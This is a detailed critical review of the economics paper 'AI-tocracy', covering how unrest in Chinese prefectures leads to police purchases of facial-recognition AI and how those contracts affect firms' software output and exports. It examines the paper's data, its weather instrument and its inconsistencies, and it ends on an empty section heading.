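# AI-tocracy: how facial recognition and Chinese autocracy reinforce each other

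## The claim and the data behind it

AI-tocracy is a state of affairs in which innovation in artificial intelligence strengthens an autocratic government, whose demand for control keeps the innovation going. In *AI-tocracy* (Quarterly Journal of Economics, 2023), the economists Martin Beraja of MIT, Andrew Kao and David Yang of Harvard, and Noam Yuchtman of the London School of Economics argue that this relationship exists in China's facial-recognition industry. They matched records of local unrest with police purchases from facial-recognition firms, and then matched those purchases with the software that the firms went on to produce.

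The authors circulated a draft in August 2021 under the subtitle "the Symbiosis of Autocrats and Innovators". The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, issued a version as a working paper that November. The journal published the final article online in March 2023 and in its August issue. By then the authors called the relationship "mutually reinforcing" rather than a symbiosis and had added export data.

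### The two conditions

Economists have usually expected autocracy and innovation to hinder each other. Rulers have reason to fear new technology because growth and technical change erode the income and privileges that come with holding power. A government that no court can restrain may also seize whatever innovators build. "AI-tocracy" accepts that innovators in China face this danger, and cites Jack Ma, founder of the technology company Alibaba, who angered the Communist Party despite being one of the country's most successful entrepreneurs.

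Some historical cases fit this view poorly. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first human into space, and imperial Germany led the world in chemical engineering. Both regimes drew strength from the science, through weapons or prestige, and paid for more of it. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, August 2021 draft) draws on these cases to identify two conditions under which autocracy and innovation can support each other. The technology must raise the ruler's chances of staying in power, and the ruler's spending on it must produce innovation beyond what the ruler uses for repression.

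The second condition is harder to meet. A government can buy tear gas for decades, for example, without doing much for the chemical industry. Even when both conditions hold, the gains have to outweigh the damage that autocracy usually does to innovation, and "AI-tocracy" states that this outcome is not inevitable. It suggests that the damage might shrink because a ruler who will keep needing the technology has a reason not to rob the people who make it, which makes a promise to respect their property more believable.

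Facial recognition software, which matches a face in a picture or video to a known identity, is a plausible candidate on both counts. Police can use it to pick out new faces in a protest and to follow people they consider suspicious in their daily lives, and people who expect to be recognised may stay at home. Local officials have a motive to buy it after unrest, because unrest tends to persist. The grievance may last, and people who have protested once may be more willing to protest again.

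On the supply side, a police contract brings a firm money, which helps cover the fixed costs of development, and often data as well. Facial-recognition systems learn from large collections of images, and the police have more of these than almost any private company. Unlike most inputs, data are not used up when a firm makes a product with them, so a firm that has trained an algorithm on police video may be able to reuse what it has learned in a product for shops. In an earlier project on the same industry, *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2023) found that data-rich police contracts led firms to develop more commercial software than data-poor ones did.

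That result did not establish that the purchases helped the government keep control, or that contracts motivated by political control had the same effect on innovation. Such contracts might instead reduce it. A firm that serves the police in a tense city could become so specialised that its products are useless to anyone else. It could also move engineers away from commercial work, or take staff and customers from rivals, leaving the industry no more inventive overall.

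### The records

To measure unrest, Beraja and colleagues used the GDELT Project, a database that applies text analysis to news reports from around the world and records who did what, where and when. They used events in China from 2014 to 2020, when over 100 news sources covered the country, as GDELT's earlier coverage is thinner. Where several outlets report the same event, the database keeps one entry. They placed each event in a prefecture, the administrative level below the province, and dropped the few that were national or international in scale. They counted 9,267 unrest events in all.

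The article defines "unrest" broadly to include protests (such as demonstrations and hunger strikes), demands (for aid, or for a change of policy or leader) and threats (to boycott, for instance). Based on the averages in its summary statistics, protests make up only about a quarter of the events and threats about 45%. The authors consider threats less politically dangerous.

The purchase data come from the Chinese Government Procurement Database, which the Ministry of Finance maintains. The authors extracted 2,997,105 contracts issued by all levels of government between 2013 and 2019, with the date, price and winning bid. To find the relevant contracts, they listed the firms that Tianyancha, a commercial database of Chinese companies, classes as producers of facial-recognition AI, and checked those labels by hand against the firms' descriptions and product lists. The resulting list has 7,837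 firms. Some specialise in the technology, like Yitu. Others are hardware makers with large software operations, like the camera company Hikvision, and a few are AI units inside conglomerates such as Baidu.

Matching the firms to the contracts gave 28,023 public-security contracts, which are purchases by police or other agencies responsible for domestic security. One of them, dated 29 August 2018, is between an AI firm and a municipal police department in Heilongjiang, a province in the north-east. To "increase the capacity of its identity information collection system", the department required a facial-recognition system covering at least 30 million people. Only 1,095 of the firms, or 14%, won any public-security contracts, and they averaged about 26 each. Other public bodies, such as hospitals, schools and state banks, awarded AI firms a further 6,557 contracts, which serve as a comparison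 group in several of the tests.

The procedure matches contracts by supplier, so the data can include a police order from a hardware maker even if facial recognition was a small part of the order. The definition of public security is also broad. Besides police, border control and the big national surveillance programmes, it includes "smart city" and digital urban-management offices, whose work is partly traffic and street maintenance. However, the main analysis leaves out contracts signed by central and provincial governments, because they belong to no single prefecture. The provincial government issued almost 40% of the public-security AI contracts in Xinjiang, one of the most heavily surveilled parts of the country.

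"AI-tocracy" measures innovation by counting software registrations. Chinese firms must register new programs and major upgrades with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the authors collected every registration by the firms on their list. They checked the records against the stock-market prospectus of Megvii, a large facial-recognition company, and the records contained all 103 releases listed there. A new registration is a modest invention, as the authors acknowledge, but firms with more registrations do have higher market values.

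The registrations do not include a product's intended customer, so the authors trained a neural network to sort the products. They labelled 13,000 by hand, using 90% for training and the rest for testing. The network sorted each product by intended customer (government, commercial or general) and separately by function. For example, a "visual recognition system for smart retail" is commercial, while a system for monitoring traffic on main roads is for government. Products with no clear customer go into the general group, which keeps doubtful cases out of the commercial count. The network was 98% accurate for function and 72% accurate for customer.

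The export dataset is the thinnest. The authors started with a 2019 Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on AI surveillance, whose bibliography has 1,300 citations on government purchases in 75 countries. They added deals from company press releases and news reports, for a total of 176 export deals by Chinese firms on their list.

"AI-tocracy" also uses several smaller datasets. The authors found 17,306 police contracts for surveillance cameras and estimated the number of cameras from the price when a contract did not state it. They collected listings of police job openings and divided them into street and desk work. They also gathered daily readings of 18 weather variables, including temperature and thunder, from the weather station nearest to each of 344 prefectures.

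### How the comparisons work

The paper reports many of its results in standard deviations, which measure how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average. This puts unrest and contracts on a common scale. An average prefecture has 2.4 unrest events per quarter, with a standard deviation of 18.5, so a rise of one standard deviation is more than seven times the average. The spread is so wide because a few places and quarters have very large counts, while most have few or no events. Public-security contracts average 1.7 per quarter, with a standard deviation of 3.5.

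Simply comparing restless and quiet prefectures would mislead, since big rich cities probably have more protests and also buy more technology. Fixed effects deal with this by giving each prefecture its own baseline and each quarter its own nationwide level. They make it possible to test whether a prefecture buys more than usual after a quarter with more unrest than usual, after accounting for the national trend. Fixed effects remove any constant difference between prefectures, but not the effect of a change in one prefecture alone, such as the arrival of an ambitious new police chief.

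To address that problem, AI-tocracy uses an instrumental variable based on weather. An instrumental variable is a source of variation that moves the supposed cause and can affect the outcome only through that cause. A thunderstorm may keep people off the streets, but it should give the police no other reason to order facial-recognition software. The paper first predicts how much unrest a prefecture would have from its weather and from whether unrest was occurring elsewhere in China on the same day, then tests whether purchases follow the predicted unrest. The method is valid only if the instrument affects purchases through unrest alone. If bad weather also changed police budgets or priorities directly, the estimate would include that effect too.

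The analysis of firms uses an event study, which aligns firms by the quarter in which each won its first contract rather than by calendar date, and follows their software output for two years before and after. If the winners were already pulling ahead before the contract, it is a poor explanation for their later success. A flat trend before the contract and a rise after it are better evidence that the contract mattered, though some other change at the same moment could still be responsible.

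### Censorship

News-based counts of unrest are hard to interpret in a country where the state controls the press. A prefecture with no unrest recorded in GDELT may have had none, or may have had unrest that nobody could report.

Beraja and colleagues have several replies to the concern that censorship produces their results. They cite research on Chinese social media by Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu that found censors have generally not targeted local unrest. The political scientist Peter Lorentzen has even argued that the central government benefits from reporting on such unrest, because it reveals what local officials would rather hide. Beraja and colleagues also compared their data with counts from other sources, including the US-funded broadcaster Radio Free Asia, and found "very similar levels". Finally, they ran their tests separately for protests, demands and threats. Censors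 presumably care more about some of these than others, so the results should differ by type if censorship were producing them.

The censorship objection is weak against the claim that unrest leads to AI purchases, but stronger against the claim that purchases reduce unrest. Steady censorship does little harm because the fixed effects absorb it. But if a prefecture tightens censorship at the same time as it buys AI, reported unrest would fall whether or not the cameras deterred anyone, and similar overall levels of unrest in two sources would not reveal this. The breakdown by type of unrest addresses this problem, but it is only partly reassuring. In the appendix, Beraja and colleagues find that all three types of unrest precede more purchases, but AI's dampening effect on later unrest is clear only for protests, which are also what officials would most want to keep out of the news. The effect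 is close to zero for demands, and the estimate for threats is large but very imprecise.

### Totals that do not match

Some of the article's numbers are also inconsistent with each other. The summary statistics give averages over 8,167 prefecture-quarters (one prefecture in one quarter), so multiplying an average by 8,167 should give roughly the total in the text. The result is close for the two kinds of contract combined, but not for either kind separately or for unrest events.

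| | Total in the text | Average per prefecture-quarter | Average × 8,167 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrest events | 9,267 | 2.419 | 19,756 |
| Public-security AI contracts | 28,023 | 1.691 | 13,810 |
| Other government AI contracts | 6,557 | 2.285 | 18,662 |
| All AI contracts | 34,580 | 3.976 | 32,472 |

The obvious explanations do not account for the mismatch between the totals and the averages. With 344 prefectures, 8,167 observations cover about 24 quarters, which matches the six years in which the unrest and contract data overlap. Six years should contain fewer unrest events than the seven-year total, but the table implies twice as many. Leaving out central and provincial buyers could explain why half of the public-security contracts are missing, but not why the number of other contracts nearly triples. The appendix's notes on data sources do not address the mismatch. The August 2021 draft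 has the same totals and averages, so this is not a printer's error in the final article.

The contract totals agree to within about 6%, so the authors most likely sorted the contracts into the two groups differently for the text and for the table. The regressions use the prefecture-quarter data, so a wrong total in the text would not by itself change any estimate, but sorting errors could, because several tests compare police contracts with the rest. The authors have deposited their data and programs in Harvard Dataverse, a public archive, so a recount could settle which figures are right.

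## Whether unrest leads to purchases, and purchases reduce unrest

The tests of political control all use the prefecture-quarter data. Beraja and colleagues start with the claim that police buy more facial-recognition AI after local unrest. For prefecture i in quarter t, they estimate the equation:

AIᵢ,ₜ₊₁ = β·Unrestᵢ,ₜ + αₜ + γᵢ + δₜXᵢ + εᵢ,ₜ

The left-hand side is the prefecture's public-security AI procurement in the next quarter, since a police department needs time to issue a contract. αₜ and γᵢ are the quarter and prefecture fixed effects. Xᵢ stands for local characteristics such as economic output, population and government revenue, whose influence δₜ can vary by quarter. εᵢ,ₜ is everything the equation leaves out. The main coefficient of interest is β, the change in purchases associated with a change in unrest.

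The estimate of β is about 0.20, and it barely changes with different controls. A prefecture with one standard deviation more unrest than usual therefore buys about 0.20 standard deviations more AI in the following quarter. By the paper's summary statistics, that is about 18 extra unrest events and 0.7 extra contracts, or one contract for every 27 events. (This assumes that the outcome is a count of contracts, as in the notes to the results table, although the text describes it as procurement per capita.) An average prefecture signs 1.7 such contracts a quarter, so procurement rises noticeably after a quarter with far more unrest than usual, but not after a handful of extra protests.

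If police bought AI because they expected trouble, or because a growing city was buying more of everything, purchases would start to climb before the unrest. "AI-tocracy" tests for this by estimating the link between unrest and purchases from two quarters before the unrest to three quarters after it. Purchases are slightly above normal beforehand, jump in the quarter after the unrest, and then fade. This pattern fits a response to unrest better than a long-running trend, though another event could still have caused both within a few months.

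After unrest, police also buy 0.42 to 0.44 standard deviations more surveillance cameras, in the same quarter that they buy more AI. Facial-recognition software needs clear video, so Beraja and colleagues take this as a sign that departments mean to use the software and are not buying it for show. They draw the same conclusion from police recruitment. One year after a department buys AI, it hires significantly fewer officers, and a larger share of the recruits go to desk jobs rather than patrols. Software that monitors the streets would reduce the need for patrols and increase the need for people to check its output. Having less money left after buying equipment could also explain the drop in hiring, but not the shift towards desk work.

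### The weather instrument

The weather instrument is meant to remove the influence of local events, such as a big redevelopment project, that could cause both unrest and purchases. "AI-tocracy" builds it from 18 daily weather variables and their interactions with one another, because thunder in thick fog may affect a crowd differently from thunder alone. The paper also lets the weather effects depend on whether unrest occurred in at least one other prefecture on the same day. On most days nobody in a given place is planning a protest, so bad weather can't prevent one. Unrest elsewhere is a rough indicator of the days when weather might matter.

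This produces a very large number of possible predictors, and a researcher who tried them one by one would sooner or later find some that worked by chance. To limit that freedom, "AI-tocracy" uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalizes the size of coefficients. The penalty pushes most coefficients to exactly zero, keeping only the predictors that improve the fit enough to outweigh it. The three with the most weight are thunder combined with unrest elsewhere, thunder combined with visibility, and rainfall combined with air pressure and unrest elsewhere. The paper then sums the daily predictions by quarter, to match the pace of procurement, and uses predicted unrest to estimate the effect on purchases.

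Beraja and colleagues argue that officials may respond even to unrest that happened only because of the weather. Officials may not be able to tell why a protest happened, and any protest may make the next one more likely.

The resulting estimate is 0.377, nearly twice the simple estimate of 0.20, or 0.348 with all the controls. "AI-tocracy" suggests that errors in the unrest counts may pull the simple estimate towards zero, or that weather mostly affects unrest in prefectures with little AI, which have more reason to buy some.

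The gap is much smaller in results reported in a footnote. The LASSO procedure splits the data at random, chooses predictors on one part and applies them to another, and a number called a seed fixes the split. The main results all use seed 1. Across the first 100 seeds, the median estimate was 0.241. The 0.377 in the table is more than 50% larger than this typical result, so 0.24 is the better figure to remember. It supports the claim that unrest leads to purchases, and it is close enough to 0.20 that the difference hardly needs explaining. Several other versions, including one that uses only rain, thunder and wind, also gave significant estimates between about 0.20 and 0.40.

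The political scientist Jonathan Mellon has raised a more general problem with weather instruments. Weather affects many things, and each could be another route by which it influences the outcome. An early draft of Mellon's review, discussed in the blog post *Piranhas in the rain* (2020), listed 137 such potential routes, and the final version, in the American Journal of Political Science (2025), gives the number as 194 in its title. According to *Weather Instruments Under Threat*, a summary of the article, Mellon reviewed 288 studies and found that plausible direct effects of weather are often large enough to overturn their results.

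Weather could also affect police purchases directly. Thunderstorms can damage outdoor cameras, poor visibility makes old ones less useful, and a bad harvest can shrink the local budget. Beraja and colleagues controlled for local output and government revenue, which left the estimate unchanged. They also ran LASSO on weather alone, without unrest elsewhere, and it selected no weather variable as a predictor of AI purchases. Police would replace storm-damaged equipment whether or not people were protesting in another province, so this result is good evidence against the simplest direct effects. Small direct effects are still possible, because LASSO also discards weak predictors.

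The authors acknowledge that weather alone does not strongly predict unrest either, so the instrument depends on combining local weather with unrest elsewhere. Thunderstorms are more common in southern China, so the method will tend to predict more unrest there in quarters when unrest is high nationwide. If southern police bought more AI in those quarters for some other reason, such as a regional security campaign, the estimate would wrongly attribute the purchases to unrest, and the fixed effects would not correct this.

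### From purchases to less unrest

The next claim is that the purchases reduce unrest. Police buy AI where unrest is high, and unrest persists, with a correlation of about 0.30 between one quarter's unrest and the next. Prefectures with a lot of AI could therefore have more unrest than others even if the AI prevented some of it, so comparing unrest in prefectures with more and less AI would not test the claim.

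Beraja and colleagues ask instead whether a prefecture with a larger AI stock reacts less to conducive weather, meaning weather that their model associates with unrest. They estimate:

Unrestᵢ,ₜ = β₁·AIstockᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + β₂·Weatherᵢ,ₜ + β₃·(Weatherᵢ,ₜ × AIstockᵢ,ₜ₋₁) + αₜ + γᵢ + δₜXᵢ + εᵢ,ₜ

Here β₂ is the effect of conducive weather on unrest in a prefecture with an average AI stock, and β₃ is the change in that effect for each additional standard deviation of stock. If AI suppresses unrest, β₃ should be negative. Mellon's criticism matters less for this test because the outcome is unrest itself, however the weather causes it.

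The table gives the main results and the results of two placebo tests. All rows except the second use the specification that controls for local economic output.

| What the prefecture has more of | Effect of conducive weather on unrest | Change in that effect per standard deviation | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police AI | 0.918 | −0.227 | 0.115 |
| Police AI, with all controls | 0.951 | −0.266 | 0.125 |
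| Police AI combined with cameras | 0.911 | −0.569 | 0.228 |
| Other agencies' AI | 0.938 | −0.044 | 0.030 |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | 0.977 | −0.011 | 0.019 |

In a prefecture with an average AI stock, weather one standard deviation more conducive to unrest is associated with 0.918 standard deviations more unrest. With one standard deviation more AI, that effect falls by 0.227, or about a quarter, to about 0.69. The 95% confidence interval is wide, running from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The reduction is significant only at the 10% level in this specification, but at the 5% level with all the controls.

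The estimate describes how AI affects surges of unrest rather than the average amount. The paper measures conducive weather relative to its mean, so β₁ is the effect of the AI stock in average weather. It is −0.008 standard deviations, or about 0.15 fewer events per quarter, and it shrinks to an insignificant −0.002 with all the controls. β₁ may understate the technology's effect because places with more unrest buy more AI. But the evidence for suppression comes almost entirely from quarters with high predicted unrest.

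The results are stronger for AI and cameras together. "AI-tocracy" reports that a one-standard-deviation increase in the combined stock halves the effect of conducive weather on unrest, though its coefficients imply a 62% reduction. However, prefectures with more of both also have about 0.25 standard deviations more unrest in average weather. The most likely reason is that unrest leads prefectures to buy more equipment, which is the problem the method was supposed to avoid. On these figures, the combination is associated with less unrest only when conducive weather is at least 0.43 standard deviations above its mean.

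Cameras without AI do not reduce the effect of conducive weather on unrest. If that result is right, the software helps deter unrest beyond any effect of people seeing a camera.

### Other differences between prefectures

Although officials can't control the weather, they choose how much AI to buy, so prefectures with large AI stocks may also have better-run governments, harsher police or calmer populations. Any of these could weaken the link between weather and unrest.

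Beraja and colleagues test several of these explanations. If competent, technology-minded governments had less unrest, AI purchases by hospitals, schools and other agencies should show the same pattern as police purchases. The estimate for those agencies is −0.044 and not significant. If past unrest had led officials to tighten control in other ways, unrest in the previous quarter should weaken the effect of weather conducive to unrest, and it does not. They also found no clear relationship between the effect and the career incentives of the city's leader, which they estimated from age, time in office and rank. Controlling for past police hiring barely changed the AI estimate, which was −0.272.

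The comparison with other agencies is less conclusive than it looks. One estimate is significant and the other is not, but the difference between them may not be significant, and the main text reports no test of it. The gap is about 0.18. If the two estimates were independent, its standard error would be about 0.12, too large to rule out chance. This calculation is rough because both estimates come from the same prefectures. A regression that included both stocks would test the difference directly.

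The tests also leave out some methods of control that may arrive with AI. One is grid management, in which cities divide neighbourhoods into small units and pay workers to watch the residents and report anything unusual. *State of Surveillance* (2020), a study by Jessica Batke and Mareike Ohlberg for the online magazine ChinaFile, describes grid management as the low-tech foundation of the newer systems. Grid workers are not police recruits, so controlling for police hiring would miss them. If prefectures expanded their grids while buying AI, the estimated effect of the software would include some of the workers' effect.

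### Contracts and working systems

All these tests use signed contracts to measure surveillance capacity. Batke and Ohlberg studied some 76,000 procurement notices from 2004 to May 2020 and concluded that purchases do not reliably predict what officials install or how well they use it. ChinaFile found an "unfinished patchwork" in which no single database held all the country's surveillance data, and a system could lose track of a person who crossed a county line. Facial recognition was often a small part of an order. When Chongxin county in Gansu province sought nearly 400 cameras in 2019, its notice listed only five as compatible with facial recognition, three for the bus station and two for a temple.

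The numbers also suggest that many contracts in "AI-tocracy" were for something other than facial recognition. Beraja and colleagues count 28,023 public-security contracts with facial-recognition firms in seven years. ChinaFile could confirm only 22,061 awards for surveillance equipment of every kind in about sixteen years. Only about 350 awarded notices in 2018 and 470 in 2019 contained the phrase "human face". Beraja and colleagues searched by supplier and ChinaFile by keyword, and many notices are too brief to list the equipment, but the gap is still wide.

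Even if contracts are a poor measure of working AI, that does not by itself undermine the suppression result. Errors unrelated to unrest should usually make a real effect harder to detect. But the errors may be related to unrest. Only 176 of the notices in ChinaFile's data came from Xinjiang, despite its enormous surveillance programme, and Batke and Ohlberg think officials probably deleted some notices after news reports about them. If officials elsewhere also hid their most sensitive purchases, the estimates of both the AI stock and the response to unrest would be wrong in the places that matter most.

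Beraja and colleagues argue that the purchases were not window dressing, because police bought the cameras and hired the desk staff that the software needs. That is good evidence of what police intended, and the procurement documents support it. Several use identical language about people who cross jurisdictions to "band together, stir up trouble, and assemble illegally". But local governments had already been told in a 2015 national policy to expand video surveillance, and authorities in a third of all counties bought equipment in 2019 alone, so much of the buying would have happened without local unrest. The quarter fixed effects control for the national pace of the campaign, but not for any tendency to start with troubled areas.

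A surveillance system may also deter people without working well. Xiao Qiang, who studies technology and human rights at the University of California, Berkeley, told ChinaFile that people who know the government is collecting their data come to control their own behaviour. Darren Byler, an anthropologist who studies the surveillance of Uyghurs, said that rumours in Xinjiang make people think the technology is better than it is. ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* concludes that the system need not work perfectly to control people effectively. Patchy installation is therefore a stronger objection to the idea that police use facial recognition to catch protesters than to the idea that AI purchases reduce protest.

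### Independent checks

No independent reanalysis of "AI-tocracy" has been found. The largest recent effort of this kind is Abel Brodeur and colleagues' *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Nature, 2026), in which teams re-examined 110 papers. Four were from the Quarterly Journal of Economics, but the project's alphabetical list does not include the title "AI-tocracy".

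The project's overall results suggest what a recheck might find. Brodeur and colleagues reproduced more than 85% of published claims from the original data and code. When the teams varied the methods, 72% of the significant estimates stayed significant and kept the same direction. Results that had only just passed the 5% threshold were especially likely to lose significance. The estimated effect of unrest on purchases is more than four times its standard error, so a modest change in method is unlikely to make it insignificant. The estimate of how much AI weakens the effect of conducive weather is only about twice its standard error, so a modest change could make it insignificant.

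## Whether police contracts make firms more innovative

The other half of the AI-tocracy argument is that police purchases lead to innovation beyond surveillance. To test this, Beraja and colleagues track the amount of software that facial-recognition firms produce before and after a police contract, and how much of it is for commercial customers.

### Before and after the first contract

The event study covers politically motivated contracts, the paper's label for police contracts signed after a quarter of above-median unrest in the buying prefecture. It uses only each firm's first government contract, because success in the first may help a firm win others. For firm i in quarter t, the equation is:

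Softwareᵢ,ₜ = Σₖ βₖ·Dₖ,ᵢ,ₜ + αₜ + γᵢ + δₜXᵢ + εᵢ,ₜ

Softwareᵢ,ₜ is the number of products the firm has registered so far. Dₖ,ᵢ,ₜ equals 1 when the firm is k quarters away from its first contract, and 0 otherwise. γᵢ and αₜ are the firm and quarter fixed effects. Each βₖ is the firm's extra software k quarters from the contract, relative to the quarter just before the contract.

Eight quarters after winning a contract, firms have about 10.7 more products than the comparison with other firms would predict. Of these, 3.5 are for government, 5.1 are commercial, and the rest have no clear customer. The paper reports the total as a 48.6% increase, measured against the 22.1 products that an average firm had registered before its contract, so it does not mean that firms developed products 48.6% faster.

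The winners were not pulling ahead before the contract. If anything, the quarterly estimates in the appendix drift downwards until two quarters before it, then turn up one quarter before. That upturn is statistically significant, so some of the rise may have begun while firms were preparing their bids. After the contract the estimates climb steadily, but in the main version they are too imprecise to be significant until the eighth quarter. Beraja and colleagues write that output is significantly higher within the first year, but that is true only in some of the other versions.

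Unrest may be more common in booming places, where AI firms also do well. Beraja and colleagues therefore also define politically motivated contracts by the unrest their weather model predicts, instead of the unrest that occurred. With this definition, the increase is 9.3 products, 3.7 of them commercial.

However, the weather does not determine which firm wins a contract. In their earlier data on the same industry, Beraja and colleagues found that firms with government contracts were about four and a half years older than the others and had more than four times the capital. Firm fixed effects remove any constant advantage these firms had, but not better growth prospects. Controlling for age and previous software output leaves the estimate at about 10.5. Police departments could still have chosen firms for potential that their records did not show, and Beraja and colleagues acknowledge that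 they cannot completely rule this out.

### Police contracts against other contracts

Winning any government contract in a tense place might help a firm, for example by giving it political connections. The paper tests for this with a triple difference. Among firms whose first contract came from a prefecture with recent unrest, it compares those that sold to the police with those that sold to other agencies, such as hospitals and schools:

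Softwareᵢ,ₜ = Σₖ βₖ·Dₖ,ᵢ,ₜ + Σₖ θₖ·Dₖ,ᵢ,ₜ·Policeᵢ + αₜ + γᵢ + δₜXᵢ + εᵢ,ₜ

Here βₖ is the change in output around a contract with an agency other than the police, and θₖ is the additional change when the buyer is the police. After eight quarters, θ is 9.8 products. The table gives the eight-quarter increase in each version, with standard errors in brackets.

| Comparison | All software | Government | Commercial |
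|---|---|---|---|
| Police contract against no contract | 10.7 (3.7) | 3.5 (1.5) | 5.1 (2.4) |
| Same, weather-predicted unrest | 9.3 (2.1) | 3.1 (0.9) | 3.7 (1.1) |
| Police contract against other agencies' contracts | 9.8 (3.4) | 2.2 (1.3) | 5.5 (2.2) |
| Same, controlling for firm size and contract value | 4.0 (3.8) | −0.1 (1.5) | 2.0 (1.6) |
| Police against other agencies, weather-predicted unrest | 7.5 (1.9) | 2.4 (0.8) | 3.2 (1.0) |
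| Same, controlling for firm size and contract value | 4.1 (1.7) | 1.5 (0.9) | 1.6 (0.6) |

Controlling for firm size and contract value cuts the estimated advantage of a police contract from 9.8 products to 4.0, which is no longer statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 3.5 products to a gain of 11.5, so the result is compatible with both no effect and the original estimate. The weather-based estimate falls to about the same size, 4.1, but it is precise enough to remain significant. The part of it that comes from commercial products also remains significant.

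Most of the fall comes from the comparison firms, which sold to other agencies. Their gain rises from 0.8 products without the controls to 4.6 with them, while the total gain for firms that sold to the police falls from 10.6 to 8.6. The two groups were quite different. In the earlier data, firms that started with a police contract had an average capital of $26.4 million, against $4.1 million for those that started with another agency. The second group also had only 174 firms nationwide, which helps explain the wide margins of error.

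Beraja and colleagues reply that controlling for a contract's value removes part of the effect they want to measure, since money is one way a contract helps a firm innovate. This is a fair point if the question is whether police spending leads to more software, but it is less helpful if the question is whether police contracts do something that equally large hospital contracts would not. The reply also does not apply to firm size, which a fair comparison should take into account. The paper combines contract value and firm size in a single index, so the effect of correcting for firm size alone is unknown. About four products is the safer estimate of the effect specific to police contracts, and even that depends on the weather-based version.

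The political motive for a police contract seems to matter little for innovation. Firms that received contracts after high unrest produced no less commercial software than firms that received them after low unrest, and perhaps somewhat more in later quarters. Tense conditions therefore do not appear to limit firms to products that only the police can use. The finding that police contracts make firms more innovative also depends less on whether the paper has identified the motive correctly.

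### Shared data

The authors' main explanation for the commercial gains is access to government data. They developed it in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, where Beraja and colleagues model a firm that makes software for both markets:

Commercial software = F(government data, private data, shared inputs, commercial staff and equipment)

Government software = G(government data, private data, shared inputs, government staff and equipment)

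The same data enter both equations because a firm can reuse them, whereas an engineer can work on only one product at a time. More government data therefore raise commercial output directly, but serving the police may take staff away from commercial work. In the model, either effect could be larger.

"AI-tocracy" compares firms that won data-rich police contracts with firms that won data-scarce ones. A contract is data-rich if the buying prefecture had an above-median number of surveillance cameras per resident when it signed, and data-scarce otherwise. Over three years, firms with data-rich contracts produced 1.9 more commercial products than firms with data-scarce ones, an increase of 20.2% over their level before the contract. They also produced 2.9 more government products, an increase of 51.9%. The two groups' trends did not differ before the contracts.

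This result did not change after controlling for the contract's value, the prefecture's wealth and the tasks in the contract, so money is a less likely explanation here than in the comparison with hospitals and schools. But data-scarce contracts were also followed by about 5.8 more commercial products over the three years, and the additional data account for only about a quarter of the combined rise. Either even a modest amount of police video helps firms considerably, or much of the benefit of a contract comes from something other than the video.

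In *Discussion of Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021)*, the economist Matilde Bombardini (2021) questioned, among other doubts about an early draft, its use of cameras per resident to measure how much data a contract provides. If Harbin had 100,000 cameras for 10.6 million people and Daqing had 50,000 for 2.9 million, the measure would rank Daqing's contracts as richer in data, although Harbin's cameras would probably record more faces. The published article defends the measure by arguing that algorithms learn from seeing the same face many times. It also reports similar results using the total number of cameras.

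Bombardini also asked whether heavily surveilled prefectures choose firms with better growth prospects. Firms with data-rich contracts started out older, larger and more productive. The published estimates hold up after controlling for those differences, but the controls cannot capture a buyer's private judgement of a firm. Another of Bombardini's questions was whether agencies with more data get a discount. More firms compete for data-rich contracts and they submit lower bids, as one would expect if the data were worth money to them, but a contract with a prominent client could also attract lower bids.

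The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody observed firms receiving the data. Beraja and colleagues infer access from the number of cameras near the buyer. They quote the founder of a leading Chinese AI firm, who called government data "the biggest source of data for AI firms like us", and they find that winners of data-rich contracts also develop more software for storing and managing data. Both suggest that the firms handle large amounts of police data, but not that they can reuse it commercially. They acknowledge that laws or technical barriers could prevent this, in which case firms might still reuse the algorithms they had trained. In Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes’ AI Innovation Advantage* (2022), Yang described this "algorithm spillover" as "our speculation".

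### What the software counts measure

A count of software registrations gives a major new system the same weight as a small tool. The count may also depend on how a firm packages its work, since one firm can register a single large program where another registers five modules. Many firms that win a police contract go on to sign more, so part of the increase in government software may just be software the police ordered in those later contracts. The count of commercial software is therefore better evidence of wider innovation.

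Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis with only new products and major upgrades, such as versions 1.0 and 2.0. The estimate stayed at about 10.8, so minor updates do not explain it. The similar estimate also suggests that the restriction removed very few registrations, and a product labeled version 1.0 can still be trivial.

The most demanding check in "AI-tocracy" looks only at video-based facial recognition, which has to match many moving faces at once and which the paper calls the most advanced part of the field. The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar. In the appendix, firms produce about 1.2 more video products after eight quarters, but the estimate is not significant. The weather-based estimate of 1.0 is significant overall and for government products. For commercial video products, both estimates are about 0.3, with standard errors of 0.3 and 0.2, and neither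 is significant. The evidence that police contracts lead to advanced commercial technology is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they lead to more commercial software.

The neural network that sorted products by customer was only 72% accurate, which adds another source of error. If it mistook government products for commercial ones, a rise in police work would look like a commercial spillover. The authors report that the network was very accurate for government software and applied the commercial label conservatively, which makes this mistake less likely. In the data paper, they also raised the confidence threshold for the commercial label from 50% to 60% and then 70%, and the results did not change. However, the most common words in the products labelled as government software include the names of Hikvision and Hisense, so the network may have classified some products by their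 maker. The labels do not affect the estimates for all software together.

### Exports

Economists often treat exporting as evidence that a firm is near the technological frontier. Beraja and colleagues find that firms whose first contract came from the police were 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than firms that first sold to other agencies in equally tense places. They describe this as a tripling of the likelihood.

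That figure seems inconsistent with another in the same passage, which says that only 1% of the firms with a politically motivated contract exported anything between 2014 and 2021. If only 1% of a group exports, it cannot lead another group by three percentage points. The discrepancy is probably because the regression weights each firm by its number of subsidiaries, so a few large corporate groups can dominate the estimate. Only 1,095 firms won any police contract, so 1% is also at most about a dozen exporters.

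The exports are also a poor test of whether the firms are at the technological frontier. The list of deals draws largely on government purchases of surveillance technology, so a sale may show only that a foreign government wanted a tool of control, not that the tool was the best available. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), by the same economists, finds that China's export advantage is greater in surveillance AI than in other frontier technologies, and that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to buy from China after unrest.

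There is better evidence that Chinese facial recognition was at the frontier. In a 2020 ranking by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Chinese firms had the four most accurate algorithms. But the ranking does not show whether police contracts were the reason.

### Firms without contracts

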